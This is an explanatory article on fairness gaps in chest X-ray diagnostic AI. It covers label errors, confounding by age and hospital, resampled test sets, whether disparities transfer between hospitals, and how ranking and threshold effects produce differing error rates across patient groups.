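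That conclusion goes further than the data. The radiologists read images, but the training labels were extracted from reports by software, and most of the errors in Rafferty and Rajan's audit arose during that extraction. Radiologists can also agree and all be wrong, as would be expected if they all tended to overlook disease in some patients. There is no figure for Black patients, the group at the centre of the dispute over race, and the figure for Asian patients is based on only 51 people. The results do make it less likely that images of women are much harder to read than images of men.

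Label errors can also cause real gaps. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes an experiment that relabelled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. It trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them on the original labels. This was done for 11 pairings of a dataset with a patient attribute, using chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images. When a model could easily tell the groups apart, accuracy fell mainly for the mislabelled group. Otherwise the errors did no significant harm, because the mislabelled group benefited from the other group's correct labels.

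Chest X-rays are vulnerable because classifiers could identify a patient's age group, race or sex from them with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, higher than for any attribute in the other kinds of image. If doctors or labellers missed a quarter of the disease in one group, a model trained on their labels would probably serve that group worse. The damage in this experiment was real because the flaw was in the training data and the test labels served as the truth, whereas the perfect model in the earlier example only appeared to have a gap because the test labels were flawed. The public datasets use the same labels for training and testing, so a gap measured on them could reflect a real difference in performance or errors in the test labels.

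Jones and Glocker also argue more generally that opposing causal explanations can fit any dataset equally well. Distinguishing unequal care from faulty labels therefore requires information from outside the dataset, such as a new reading of the images.

### How independent the datasets are

If a shared flaw can pass for a replication, the value of each comparison depends on what the two datasets have in common.

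| Datasets that show the same gap | Flaws they could share |
|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | The labeller, the list of labels, and patients from American teaching hospitals |
| NIH and either of these | Trouble with negation and uncertainty in report-reading software; American patients |
| PadChest and an American dataset | Errors of software that reads reports, although physicians labelled 27% of PadChest |
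| VinDr-CXR and any of the others | Neither labeller nor reports; possibly the same age differences in health |

MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the only pair that records race, are also the most similar and share a labeller, so a race gap that appears in both could still come from a labelling fault. The sex gap in the 2021 study is consistent with this explanation, since it reversed only at NIH, which used different labelling software. But NIH's patients are also unusual, which could also explain the reversal.

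The labeller is a poor explanation for the age gap. CheXzero, which learned from images and reports without any disease labels, had similar disparities on VinDr-CXR, where radiologists labelled the images directly. Prevalence remains a good explanation, since young patients tend to be healthier than old ones almost everywhere, but that makes it odd to call it a dataset flaw. A gap with this cause would also appear at new hospitals, where it would harm young patients who are sick.

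The relabelled NIH images in SIIM-ACR allow a more direct test, because the patients and images stay the same while the labels change. If a pneumothorax gap disappeared under the new labels, that would suggest label error; otherwise, the gap would have to come from something else, at least for this disease.

### Confounding by age, hospital and view

The other letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* by Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), argues that researchers have to account for confounding factors before they attribute a difference to a patient group. A confounding factor is related to both the group and the error rate. Age is an obvious possibility in comparisons by race. In Glocker and colleagues' samples, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than white and Asian patients in CheXpert, and two to five years younger in MIMIC-CXR. Models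 underdiagnose younger patients more often, so these age differences may explain part of the gap between racial groups.

Differences between hospitals can also confound comparisons between racial groups when datasets are combined. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined the test patients of several datasets, all 552 Hispanic patients and 1,567 of the 2,082 Black patients came from MIMIC-CXR, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from CheXpert. Comparing Black and Asian patients in the combined data therefore largely means comparing patients in Boston with patients at Stanford, and the No Finding label is about four times as common in MIMIC-CXR as in CheXpert.

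Differences in prevalence can also produce a gap through the choice of measure. Mottez and colleagues report an average race gap of 8.7 points in the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the share of a model's positive calls that are correct as the threshold changes. A model that scored images at random would have an area about equal to the prevalence of the disease. In their CheXpert data, 18.3% of the images of Black patients and 11.5% of those of white patients showed an enlarged heart, so random scores would produce a gap of nearly seven points for that condition.

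The mix of X-ray views also differs between groups. In the data behind *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 75.9% of the images of white patients were anteroposterior (AP), compared with 72.1% for Asian, 68.9% for Black and 66.1% for Hispanic patients. AP images often come from patients too ill to stand, so a model might learn to treat the view as a sign of disease. A hypothetical model might wrongly call sick patients healthy in 30% of posteroanterior (PA) images and 10% of AP images. If sick patients had the same mix of views as all patients, this model would make that error in 16.2% of images of sick Black patients and 14.8% of images of sick white patients, even if it treated both groups identically within each view.

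That 1.4-point gap is small, and it could not exceed seven points whatever the error rates, because the two groups' shares of AP images differ by only seven points. View alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large race gap. The gap could be larger if the mix of views differed more among sick patients, or if other acquisition settings, such as exposure, also varied by group.

To address this problem, Lotter (2024) tested a separate threshold for each view. In the example above, thresholds that gave an FPR of 15% in both views would remove the gap without requiring patients' race. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Lotter's thresholds reduced the underdiagnosis gap between race groups. View was therefore part of the cause, or at least a useful variable to adjust for. Differences between hospitals cannot explain the whole gap, because when Lotfinia and colleagues tested each hospital separately,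 107 of 117 models had a significant race gap in FPR at one hospital and 54 did at the other.

### What the criticism leaves standing

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to both letters, and their original paper already contains a partial defence. It defines bias as a difference in performance for or against a group, whatever the reason, so a gap that arises from age or prevalence is still a bias. A sick young woman whom the program labels healthy may go untreated, even if the error has a statistical explanation.

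The defence works against confounding and prevalence, which change the explanation of a gap but not the fact that patients were missed. It fails against label error, as in the example of the perfect model, which missed no patients. Bernhardt and colleagues anticipated the argument that only the consequences for patients matter, and they reply that biased labels make it hard to tell whether a model is biased at all. The definition also does not support the claim that unequal care causes the gap, and that claim is the main reason to expect the gap at other hospitals.

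### Resampled test sets

Glocker and colleagues tried to measure how much of the race gap comes from differences in the make-up of the groups. They trained one network on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR, using only Black, white and Asian patients, and set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% across all patients. They then resampled the test images, some more than once, so that the three groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. The table shows the gap between Black and white patients, in percentage points, before and after resampling.

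| Measure | Dataset | Before: Black / white | Gap before | After: Black / white | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, No Finding | CheXpert | 23% / 20% | +3 | 20% / 20% | 0 |
| FPR, No Finding | MIMIC-CXR | 25% / 19% | +6 | 21% / 20% | +1 |
| Sensitivity, pleural effusion | CheXpert | 71% / 77% | −6 | 72% / 78% | −6 |
| Sensitivity, pleural effusion | MIMIC-CXR | 79% / 84% | −5 | 80% / 85% | −5 |

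For No Finding, resampling removed almost all of the race gap in the false-positive rate (FPR) at both hospitals. This is the best evidence that the race gap in underdiagnosis reflects who the patients are. Making No Finding equally common in each group could not have done this by itself, because the FPR counts only images without that label, so the reduction must come mostly from matching the ages and diseases of the sick patients. But a hospital cannot resample its patients, and on the original MIMIC-CXR images, the model classified 25% of Black patients labelled sick as healthy, compared with 19% of white patients.

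The gap for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) hardly changed after resampling, so age and prevalence do not explain it. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. Their CheXpert results support this, with an AUROC of 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients after resampling. But in MIMIC-CXR the AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients, at 0.90 against 0.89, which suggests that the model gave Black patients lower scores overall but had no difficulty reading their images. Label error could also explain the gap, since resampling cannot correct it and both datasets used the same labeller.

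Resampling patients to match them on some characteristics can unbalance others. In CheXpert, sensitivity for No Finding was 79% for both sexes before resampling, but 78% for women and 82% for men afterwards. A study that reported only the resampled results would have found a sex gap that was absent in the original sample.

Glocker and colleagues also ran each model on the other hospital's images. On CheXpert images, both models had an FPR on No Finding of 23% for Black patients and 20% for white patients. On MIMIC-CXR images, both had 25% and 19%. The gap depended on the test images rather than on where the model was trained, which they take as a sign that the composition of the test sets causes it. Even if both models learned the same bias from labels produced by the same software, that would not explain why the gap was twice as large on MIMIC-CXR images.

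Another experiment by the same group limits how much flaws in the test data can explain. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) built three classifiers on a foundation model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They compared these classifiers with their CheXpert network on CheXpert test images, again resampled for race, age and prevalence, and measured performance as sensitivity minus false positive rate. On No Finding, the three classifiers scored 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than their average over all groups, and on pleural effusion they scored 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. The CheXpert network had much smaller disparities.

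All four classifiers were tested on the same images and labels, so a flaw in the test set cannot explain why some had wider gaps than others. The cause must be in the foundation model. Its developers had also used software to extract training labels from radiology reports, so faulty labels may still have caused the problem, but if so, they did it by changing how the model processes patients' images.

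## The case that fairness must be measured at each hospital

In Glocker and colleagues' experiments, the size of the gap between subgroups varied with both the test images and the classifier. A study of one model at one hospital therefore cannot show that the model will be fair to patients at another.

Local practice also affects measured disparities, because the FPR on No Finding is an average over the sick patients a hospital X-rays. Suppose a program labels 5% of patients with severe disease and 25% of those with mild disease as healthy, with no difference between women and men. At a hospital where half the sick patients of each sex have mild disease, the FPR is 15% for both. At a second hospital, doctors send women for an X-ray earlier, so mild cases make up 70% of sick women but still 50% of sick men. The FPR there is 19% for women and 15% for men. The same program still treats equally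 sick patients alike, but it now underdiagnoses women more often, which even a perfect study at the first hospital would have missed.

Developers train and validate most models on data from a single source and then deploy them widely, according to a news report on the 2024 transfer study (Medical Xpress, 2024). Yang and colleagues, who ran the study, point out that the US Food and Drug Administration relies on the developer's own assessment and does not require testing on outside data.

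### Which changes a gap survives

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) explains when a fairness property carries over from one hospital to another. The study used skin photographs and intensive care records, not chest X-rays, but its reasoning applies to any image in which disease causes the visible signs.

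A causal diagram of chest X-ray data has arrows from causes to effects. A patient's age and sex affect which diseases the patient has, and all three affect the image. The hospital is another variable, and an arrow from it marks something that differs between hospitals. An arrow to age and sex means that one hospital has, say, older patients. An arrow to disease means that a disease is more common at one hospital among patients of the same age and sex, or that doctors there record it differently. An arrow to the image means that patients of the same age and sex, with the same disease, produce different images, perhaps because the hospital uses another scanner.

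A gap in sensitivity or FPR stays the same if patients with the same label and in the same group have the same range of images at both hospitals. With $X$ for the image, $S$ for the hospital, $Y$ for the label and $A$ for the group, the condition is

$$X \perp S \mid Y, A$$

This condition means that once the label and the group are known, the hospital adds no information about the image. The program is then equally likely to call a sick woman healthy at either hospital, and the same is true for sick men, so the gap between women and men stays the same even if one hospital has more women or more disease. Other measures need other conditions. For example, a gap in the share of patients whom the program calls healthy can change if disease becomes more common in one group.

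The condition is strict. It fails for the women with milder disease, because their images differ even though their label is the same. It also fails when the labeller changes, because different images then get the same label. In a comparison between the sexes, it fails even if only age differs, because the sick women at one hospital are then older than those at the other.

The threshold also has to stay the same. In the invented table of scores for groups A and B, the FPR gap was 10 points at a threshold of 0.6 and would be 15 points at 0.3. With equal numbers of healthy and sick patients, F1 is slightly higher at 0.3 (0.77 against 0.76). If the next hospital has twice as many healthy patients as sick ones, with the same spread of scores, F1 is higher at 0.6 (0.70 against 0.64). A team that picks the threshold with the higher F1 at each hospital would therefore report a gap of 15 points at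 the first and 10 at the second, although healthy and sick patients in each group score as before.

### Skin photographs and intensive care records

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 12,024 cases from an American teledermatology service to recognise 26 skin conditions, then ran it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a case as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions. In the American test data, accuracy differed by only 1.05 points between the best and worst age groups. In Colombia the difference was 12.86 points: accuracy was 82% for patients aged 18 to 29 and 69% for those aged 65 and over. The older group had only 226 cases, so the true gap could plausibly be about 5 to 20 points, but even the low end is well above the American figure.

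They then tested whether each arrow in the diagram was present. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Three of the 27 labels differed significantly in frequency after adjustment for age and sex, and the images differed even after adjustment for age, sex and condition. Because all three arrows were present, there was no guarantee that fairness would transfer.

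A second model used intensive care records from a Boston hospital to predict whether a patient would stay more than three days. The researchers developed it with data from 17,641 patients in the hospital's general units, then ran it on patients in the cardiac units. Accuracy differed by about seven points between age groups in both places, but the model performed relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units. Comparing only the size of the gap would miss this reversal. If a disparity can change direction between units of one hospital, one measurement per hospital may not be enough.

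### 3,456 models from Boston

The main evidence from chest X-rays comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR. They trained one model for each combination of four labels to detect (No Finding, effusion, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart), four patient attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings of the training parameters and three random starts. The six methods were ordinary training, two that gave more weight to small groups or groups the model served badly, two that penalised the model when a second network could predict a patient's group from the model's internal representation of the image, and one that averaged the model's parameters over the course of training.

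The researchers then ran the models on CheXpert, NIH, SIIM-ACR, PadChest and VinDr-CXR, usually merging the five into one external dataset. These datasets are less varied than their number suggests, because SIIM-ACR reuses NIH images and every external result on race comes from Stanford.

On MIMIC-CXR images, the standard models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, the false negative rate differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, and some fairness methods closed this gap with little loss of AUROC. But models with small gaps at the hospital where they were trained did not reliably have small gaps at other hospitals. For some combinations of label and attribute, models that were fairer at the training hospital tended to be less fair at others.

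Yang and colleagues reset the threshold for each dataset to maximise F1. This is reasonable, since a hospital might well do the same, but the new threshold could cause some of the change in a gap. They also tested whether disease frequency and images differed between datasets, and found statistically significant differences for most patient groups. In datasets this large, even trivial differences will be significant. The result means that Schrouff and colleagues' guarantee does not apply, but it does not show how much a gap is likely to change.

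### Splitting an external gap into parts

To see where an external gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into the original gap and the change for each group. If $L(g, D)$ is the error rate for group $g$ on dataset $D$, their formula, slightly rearranged, is

$$L(g_1, \text{new}) - L(g_2, \text{new}) = [L(g_1, \text{home}) - L(g_2, \text{home})] + [L(g_1, \text{new}) - L(g_1, \text{home})] - [L(g_2, \text{new}) - L(g_2, \text{home})]$$

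The gap between two groups at an external hospital equals the gap at the home hospital, plus the change for the first group, minus the change for the second. The home terms cancel, so this formula holds for any model and any measure. It can show which group's results changed between hospitals, but not why.

Their example is the CheXpert model, whose sex gap went from −0.1 points at home to 3.2 on MIMIC-CXR. If the gap is the rate for women minus the rate for men, the home gap and the rises in FPR for women and men give −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0 rather than 3.2. Rounding could barely explain the difference, and only if the errors in all three figures shifted the sum in the same direction. More likely, −0.1 is the rate for men minus the rate for women. Reversing its sign gives 0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2, which matches the reported gap. The two gaps would then follow opposite sign conventions. This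 hardly matters here because the home gap is close to zero, but with a home gap of five points, the same error would shift the total by ten.

Nearly all of the external gap came from the larger rise for women. Yang and colleagues suggest that a fix should target whatever affected women more in the move from Stanford to Boston, but the formula does not identify what that was. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, links the rise to a shift in the operating point, the balance between sensitivity and FPR at which the model runs.

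The threshold may have contributed to that shift. No Finding is much more common in MIMIC-CXR than in CheXpert, and when healthy patients are more common, the threshold that maximizes F1 usually gives a higher FPR. If the researchers reset the threshold here as they did elsewhere, this would have raised the FPR for both sexes, but it would not by itself explain why the rise was so much larger for women. A hospital that kept the Stanford threshold might have found a different gap.

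### Whether a fix travels

Hospitals may still need to check for gaps that developers have tried to remove before release, because a correction can work in one setting and fail in another. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the intensive care model's predictions to equalise error rates between age groups in the general units. The adjustment cut the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units the gap grew from about 7 points to 11.4. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that a correction made at one site is sure to carry over in only a few cases, mostly when the sites differ only in their mix of patient groups.

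A fairness fix can also make a model less accurate at the hospital where it was trained. Zhang and colleagues compared nine training methods on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Three of them add a penalty for unequal error rates, and in the No Finding models the gaps between ethnic groups shrank to zero as the penalty grew. But AUROC fell sharply and no group benefited, since any gain in sensitivity came with a loss of specificity. The methods designed to help the worst-served group did no better than training on equal numbers from each group. If a model reached equal error rates by getting worse for everyone, and those rates became unequal again at the next hospital, patients there would get lower accuracy without the equality.

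Yang and colleagues had more success at closing gaps without losing AUROC, perhaps because they could pick the best compromises from thousands of models. But their fairer No Finding models had lower F1 scores and larger differences between groups in calibration, which is how closely a score of 0.3, for example, matches a 30% chance of being healthy.

A fix that narrows one gap between groups can widen another. Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, studied pneumonia models trained on NIH images. Their fix combined equal sampling of women and men with a penalty for encoding sex. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Fairness-aware training improves pneumonia AI performance across sexes*, the fix narrowed the differences between the sexes in AUROC and FPR but widened the difference in sensitivity from 2.0 to 5.6 points. The test set had only 250 pneumonia images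 from each sex, so the wider gap could be due to chance. The study used a single dataset, so it does not show whether any of these changes would hold at another hospital.

#### Models that encode less about the patient

Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose, from home data alone, a model that would be fair elsewhere. They kept the models whose AUROC was close to that of the best ordinary model and compared eight rules for choosing among them. The benchmark was the model with the smallest external gap, which cannot be identified without the external data. They repeated the comparison for all 42 available combinations of external dataset, label and attribute, 16 of which used CheXpert.

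Choosing the model whose internal representation held the least information about the patient's group led to smaller external gaps, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest home gap. This makes sense if models use age or sex as a shortcut to predict disease, because the link between age and disease may be stronger or weaker at another hospital. The best of the six training methods also limits this information, by training the model to keep a second network from identifying the patient's group.

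Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) object in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness* that completely hiding a patient's group from the program can create a gap. If the internal representation has the same distribution in two groups, the program must call the same share of each group healthy, even when one group is healthier. Suppose 40 of 100 patients in group A and 20 of 100 in group B are healthy, and the program calls 30 healthy in each. In group A, all 30 of those calls could be correct. In group B, at least 10 must be wrong, giving an FPR of at least 12.5% (10 of 80 sick patients). In general, the shares of patients misclassified in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in prevalence, here 20 points.

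Whether a patient's group stays hidden in a model's representations also depends on the mix of patients. Each group's representations come from both healthy and sick members, so if disease becomes more common in one group, the groups' representations differ overall and the group becomes recognisable again. Hiding the group separately among healthy patients and among sick patients avoids this problem, provided that the images of healthy and sick patients in each group stay the same.

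Parikh and colleagues tested both approaches on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income. Hiding the group across everyone widened the gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.40 and lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.79. Hiding it separately within each outcome narrowed the gap to 0.08, with an AUROC of 0.86. They also ran experiments on two CheXpert labels and concluded that the results as a whole support their argument.

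The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Parikh and colleagues found that most methods fail to remove the group information fully, and Yang and colleagues only chose models with less of it. Removing some of the information may discourage shortcuts without forcing the program to call equal shares of each group healthy. However, Yang and colleagues tried both ways of hiding this information, and the one that ignores whether patients are sick had the smallest external gaps. That result is harder to reconcile with the theory, under which this method should be the less stable of the two.

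#### Synthetic training images

Synthetic images have the best record so far. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained an image generator on 201,055 CheXpert images and added its output to the training data for a classifier of five conditions. They then tested it on 17,723 NIH images. Average AUROC was 5.2% higher than without the synthetic images, and the difference in AUROC between the sexes was 44.6% smaller. On CheXpert, the difference between racial groups also shrank by 31.7%, but NIH does not record race, so nobody could check whether that improvement transferred. AUROC also does not measure performance at a particular threshold, so women could still have had a higher underdiagnosis rate.

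Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, measured underdiagnosis. They generated 565,154 images with a program trained on MIMIC-CXR, prompting it for each sex and racial group in turn so that minorities were far better represented than in the real data. They trained a classifier first on these images and then on about 66,000 real ones. AUROC rose from 0.772 to 0.798 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.661 to 0.726 on NIH. Across five datasets, the underdiagnosis gap fell by 19.3%.

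This is progress on images from other hospitals, achieved without making the model worse for anyone. But about four-fifths of the gap remained on average across the five datasets, and it may have grown in some of them. A hospital that bought such a model would still have to measure its own gap.

### Gaps that do transfer

Some gaps, most clearly those between age groups, are more predictable than this view suggests. For effusion, Yang and colleagues found that the models with wider age gaps on MIMIC-CXR almost always had wider age gaps on the external images. CheXzero's disparities also carried over to three other datasets, including VinDr-CXR, as one would expect if they arise because young patients are healthier.

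Part of this agreement may come from the labels. Zhang and colleagues asked a radiologist to read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the labelling software had marked No Finding, and the radiologist agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The radiologist agreed least often for patients over 80 and most often for those aged 18 to 40, with no significant difference by sex or ethnicity. The same software could produce a similar age pattern at another hospital, though not on VinDr-CXR, which radiologists labelled.

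If a model underdiagnoses young patients at several hospitals, the next hospital should assume it will do so there too until its own data show otherwise. The absence of a gap is much weaker evidence about the next hospital, as the CheXpert model's near-zero sex gap on CheXpert data shows.

Local testing also requires many patients. If the FPR is around 20%, a hospital needs about 2,450 sick women and as many sick men, all with reliable diagnoses, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point gap at the 5% significance level. Many hospitals would need years to collect data on that many sick patients from a small racial group, and the patients or equipment might change in the meantime. Those hospitals will have to rely partly on results from elsewhere, preferably from places with similar patients, the same definition of disease and the same threshold.

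## Ranking differences and threshold differences

How likely a gap is to reappear at another hospital depends partly on its cause. A model may be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in one group, which lowers that group's AUROC. If this happens because the model has learned less about what disease looks like in that group, the gap should persist across hospitals. Alternatively, the model may rank patients equally well within both groups but give one group higher scores overall, as in the earlier table of made-up counts. The gap then depends on the threshold and the local patients, and it can easily change size or sign.

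### The same ranking with different error rates

Suppose a model's scores for pneumonia follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale that can go below zero. In group A, healthy patients average 0 and sick patients 1.5. In group B, both averages are 0.3 higher. The model calls an image positive at 0.66 or more. With $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ for the healthy and sick averages, $\tau$ for the threshold and $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function,

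$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \quad \text{FPR} = 1-\Phi(\tau-\mu_0), \quad \text{sensitivity} = 1-\Phi(\tau-\mu_1)$$

AUROC depends only on the distance between the two averages, while the error rates also depend on where the averages lie relative to the threshold. The table adds a second hospital, where group B scores 0.3 lower than group A, and a group C whose sick patients are harder to recognise.

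| Group | Average score, healthy / sick | AUROC | FPR | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, both hospitals | 0 / 1.5 | 0.856 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| B, first hospital | 0.3 / 1.8 | 0.856 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| B, second hospital | −0.3 / 1.2 | 0.856 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| C | 0 / 1.2 | 0.802 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

Group B's FPR is about 10 points above group A's at the first hospital and almost 9 points below it at the second. A study at the first hospital would therefore report too many false alarms in group B, and a study at the second would report too many missed cases, although the model ranks images equally well for both groups at both hospitals. For group C, no threshold gives both of group A's rates. A threshold of 0.36 would raise group C's sensitivity to 0.80, but its FPR would then be 0.36.

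A model with equal AUROCs across groups can still disadvantage one group when it ranks patients in a queue without a threshold. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, point out that each group's AUROC compares patients only with others in that group, whereas a queue mixes the groups. At the first hospital, a random sick patient from group B outscores a random healthy patient from group A 90% of the time, but a sick patient from group A outscores a healthy one from group B only 80% of the time. Kallus and Zhou found a much larger difference in scores for predicting violent reoffending, even though the AUROC was slightly higher for Black defendants than for white ones (0.737 against 0.701). A Black defendant who did not reoffend was ranked as safer than a white defendant who did in only 60% of pairs, while a white defendant who did not reoffend was ranked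 as safer than a Black defendant who did in 81%.

### Single models

Several teams had already seen shifted scores in single models. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, the preprint of the resampling study, give these results for their MIMIC-CXR model before resampling:

| Label | AUROC, Black / white | FPR, Black / white | Sensitivity, Black / white |
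|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 0.85 / 0.85 | 25% / 19% | 80% / 75% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.91 / 0.89 | 15% / 22% | 79% / 84% |

The model scores Black patients higher for No Finding and lower for effusion, so they look healthier on both labels. Sensitivity minus FPR on No Finding is 0.55 for both groups. Glocker and colleagues conclude that most such shifts mean a model performs differently for a group but not worse, though they add that more underdiagnosis would still matter in practice.

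Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on No Finding in MIMIC-CXR, with no significant difference between Black and white patients in AUROC or calibration. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) also found this in *meval*, where they kept only one image per patient. Their AUROC result is weak evidence because they sampled only 35 No Finding images from each of five racial groups and could easily have missed a gap of 0.10. All three teams used the same hospital's patients and the same type of network, so their agreement is little evidence about other hospitals or models.

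### Race gaps in 117 models

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the pattern is general. They took nine public image encoders, three pretrained on medical images and six on general ones, and left them unchanged. For each encoder and each of 13 findings, they fitted a logistic regression to at most 100,000 images pooled from all the chest X-ray datasets. This gave 117 models, each with a single threshold applied to every group and hospital. To estimate how large the gap between the best and worst groups would be by chance alone, they resampled patients 1,000 times, keeping each patient's images together. They also corrected for the number of models tested.

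| Race gap within one hospital | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median AUROC gap (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Models with a significant FPR gap | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median FPR gap in points (expected by chance) | 11.8 (3.8) | 5.9 (2.9) |
| Models with a significant sensitivity gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |

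The 13 findings exclude the No Finding label, so these FPR gaps reflect differences in false alarms, not underdiagnosis. The CheXpert gaps may be smaller partly because that comparison had three racial groups instead of four.

Differences in X-ray view and age did not fully explain the FPR gaps. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients with the same hospital, X-ray view and age band, the average race gap in FPR was still significant in 88 of the 117 models.

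They then added 299 models, built on 22 encoders they trained themselves and one with random weights. Again, no race gap in AUROC was significant at either hospital, while the FPR gap was significant in 259 models in MIMIC-CXR and 140 in CheXpert. Training an encoder on equal numbers of images from each racial group did not reduce the FPR gap, which had a median of 9.6 points, compared with 9.2 for the public encoders. The random encoder had a gap of 9.3 points. The gap therefore probably comes from the images and labels used to fit the final classifier, not from how the encoder was trained. Even random weights preserve some information about race. In experiments by Glocker and colleagues, a classifier built on a random network recognised patients' race with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.75.

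#### The order of the groups

If the groups' scores differ by a shift, the group with the lowest false positive rate (FPR) should also have the lowest sensitivity. In MIMIC-CXR, the same racial group had both in 60 of the 117 models, about twice the 29 that Lotfinia and colleagues would expect if the two rankings were unrelated. Hispanic patients had the lowest FPR in 89 models and the lowest sensitivity in 61, and white patients had the highest FPR in 75.

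The clearest case of a threshold difference is patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR. Hispanic patients had a median FPR of 13% and a median sensitivity of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for white patients. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, those rates would imply AUROCs of 0.79 for Hispanic patients and 0.78 for white patients, so a shift in scores of about half a standard deviation would explain nearly all of the difference. This is only a rough check, because the medians come from many models.

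In CheXpert, Black patients had the lowest FPR in 68 models and the lowest sensitivity in 69. But the same group had both the lowest FPR and the lowest sensitivity in only 48 models, compared with 39 expected. This excess is small, and it is weaker evidence because the models share the same patients. The CheXpert comparison has no Hispanic group, so it cannot fully replicate the ranking of groups in MIMIC-CXR.

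### Sex, age and insurance

The sex gaps look much like the race gaps, except in PadChest. The table counts the models with a significant gap.

| Dataset | Models tested | AUROC gap between the sexes | FPR gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 117 | 0 | 93 |
| CheXpert | 117 | 0 | 55 |
| NIH | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| PadChest | 54 | 8 | 46 |
| VinDr-CXR | 90 | 0 | 36 |

Eight PadChest models had an AUROC gap between the sexes. Seven of them detect an enlarged heart, and their AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women than for men. This counts against Rafferty and Rajan's finding that AUROC is lower for women, which had seemed the sex disparity most likely to replicate. The absence of any FPR gap at NIH is less informative, because the 25,596 test images come from only 2,797 patients and resampling by patient leaves wide uncertainty.

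The sex gaps also matched the pattern a shift would produce. The sex with the lower FPR had the lower sensitivity in 102 of 117 models in MIMIC-CXR and 87 in CheXpert, compared with about 59 expected by chance.

For age, the accuracy of the ranking itself differs between groups. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models had a significant age gap in AUROC, and 116 had one in FPR. Zhang and colleagues also found much lower AUROCs for older patients when their models predicted No Finding in MIMIC-CXR. Setting a separate threshold for each age band could not fully remove such gaps, which may be one reason they reappear across hospitals more reliably than gaps by race or sex.

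Age probably explains most of the insurance gaps. These gaps resemble the age gaps, with 59 models having significant gaps in AUROC and 116 in FPR. Patients aged 60 or over account for 81% of the images from Medicare patients, but only about 30% of those from patients with Medicaid or private insurance. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients in the same age band, no AUROC gaps and only 18 FPR gaps remained significant. Some real insurance gaps may have gone undetected because the groups in this comparison were smaller.

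### How combining hospitals creates ranking gaps

When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the test patients from all hospitals, the race gap in AUROC became significant in 40 of the 117 models. The FPR gap became significant in all 117, and its median rose to 21 points.

A formula from Kallus and Zhou helps to explain the new AUROC gaps. They show that the AUROC of a mixed population is a weighted average over pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups. The same arithmetic works for hospitals. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.856 within each of two hospitals but scores every patient one standard deviation higher at the second. One racial group comes entirely from the first hospital, so its AUROC is still 0.856. Another has half its sick and half its healthy patients at each hospital, and its combined AUROC is

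$$0.5 \times 0.856 + 0.25 \times 0.962 + 0.25 \times 0.638 = 0.828$$

The last two terms come from pairs that cross hospitals. The model ranks a sick patient at the second hospital above a healthy one at the first 96.2% of the time, but only 63.8% of the time when the hospitals are reversed. The combined data therefore show an AUROC gap of almost 0.03 between two groups whose images the model ranks equally well within each hospital. Racial groups are also spread unevenly across the hospitals in Lotfinia and colleagues' combined test set, so a study of several hospitals should report results for each one separately.

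### Ranking gaps too small to detect

The models may rank some racial groups less accurately than others even though the AUROC gaps were not significant. In the median model, an observed gap had to exceed about 0.082 in MIMIC-CXR or 0.065 in CheXpert to reach significance, even before the correction for testing many models. The gap between groups A and C in the example is 0.054, which a typical test at either hospital would not have detected, yet it means nine more missed cases per 100 sick patients at the same FPR.

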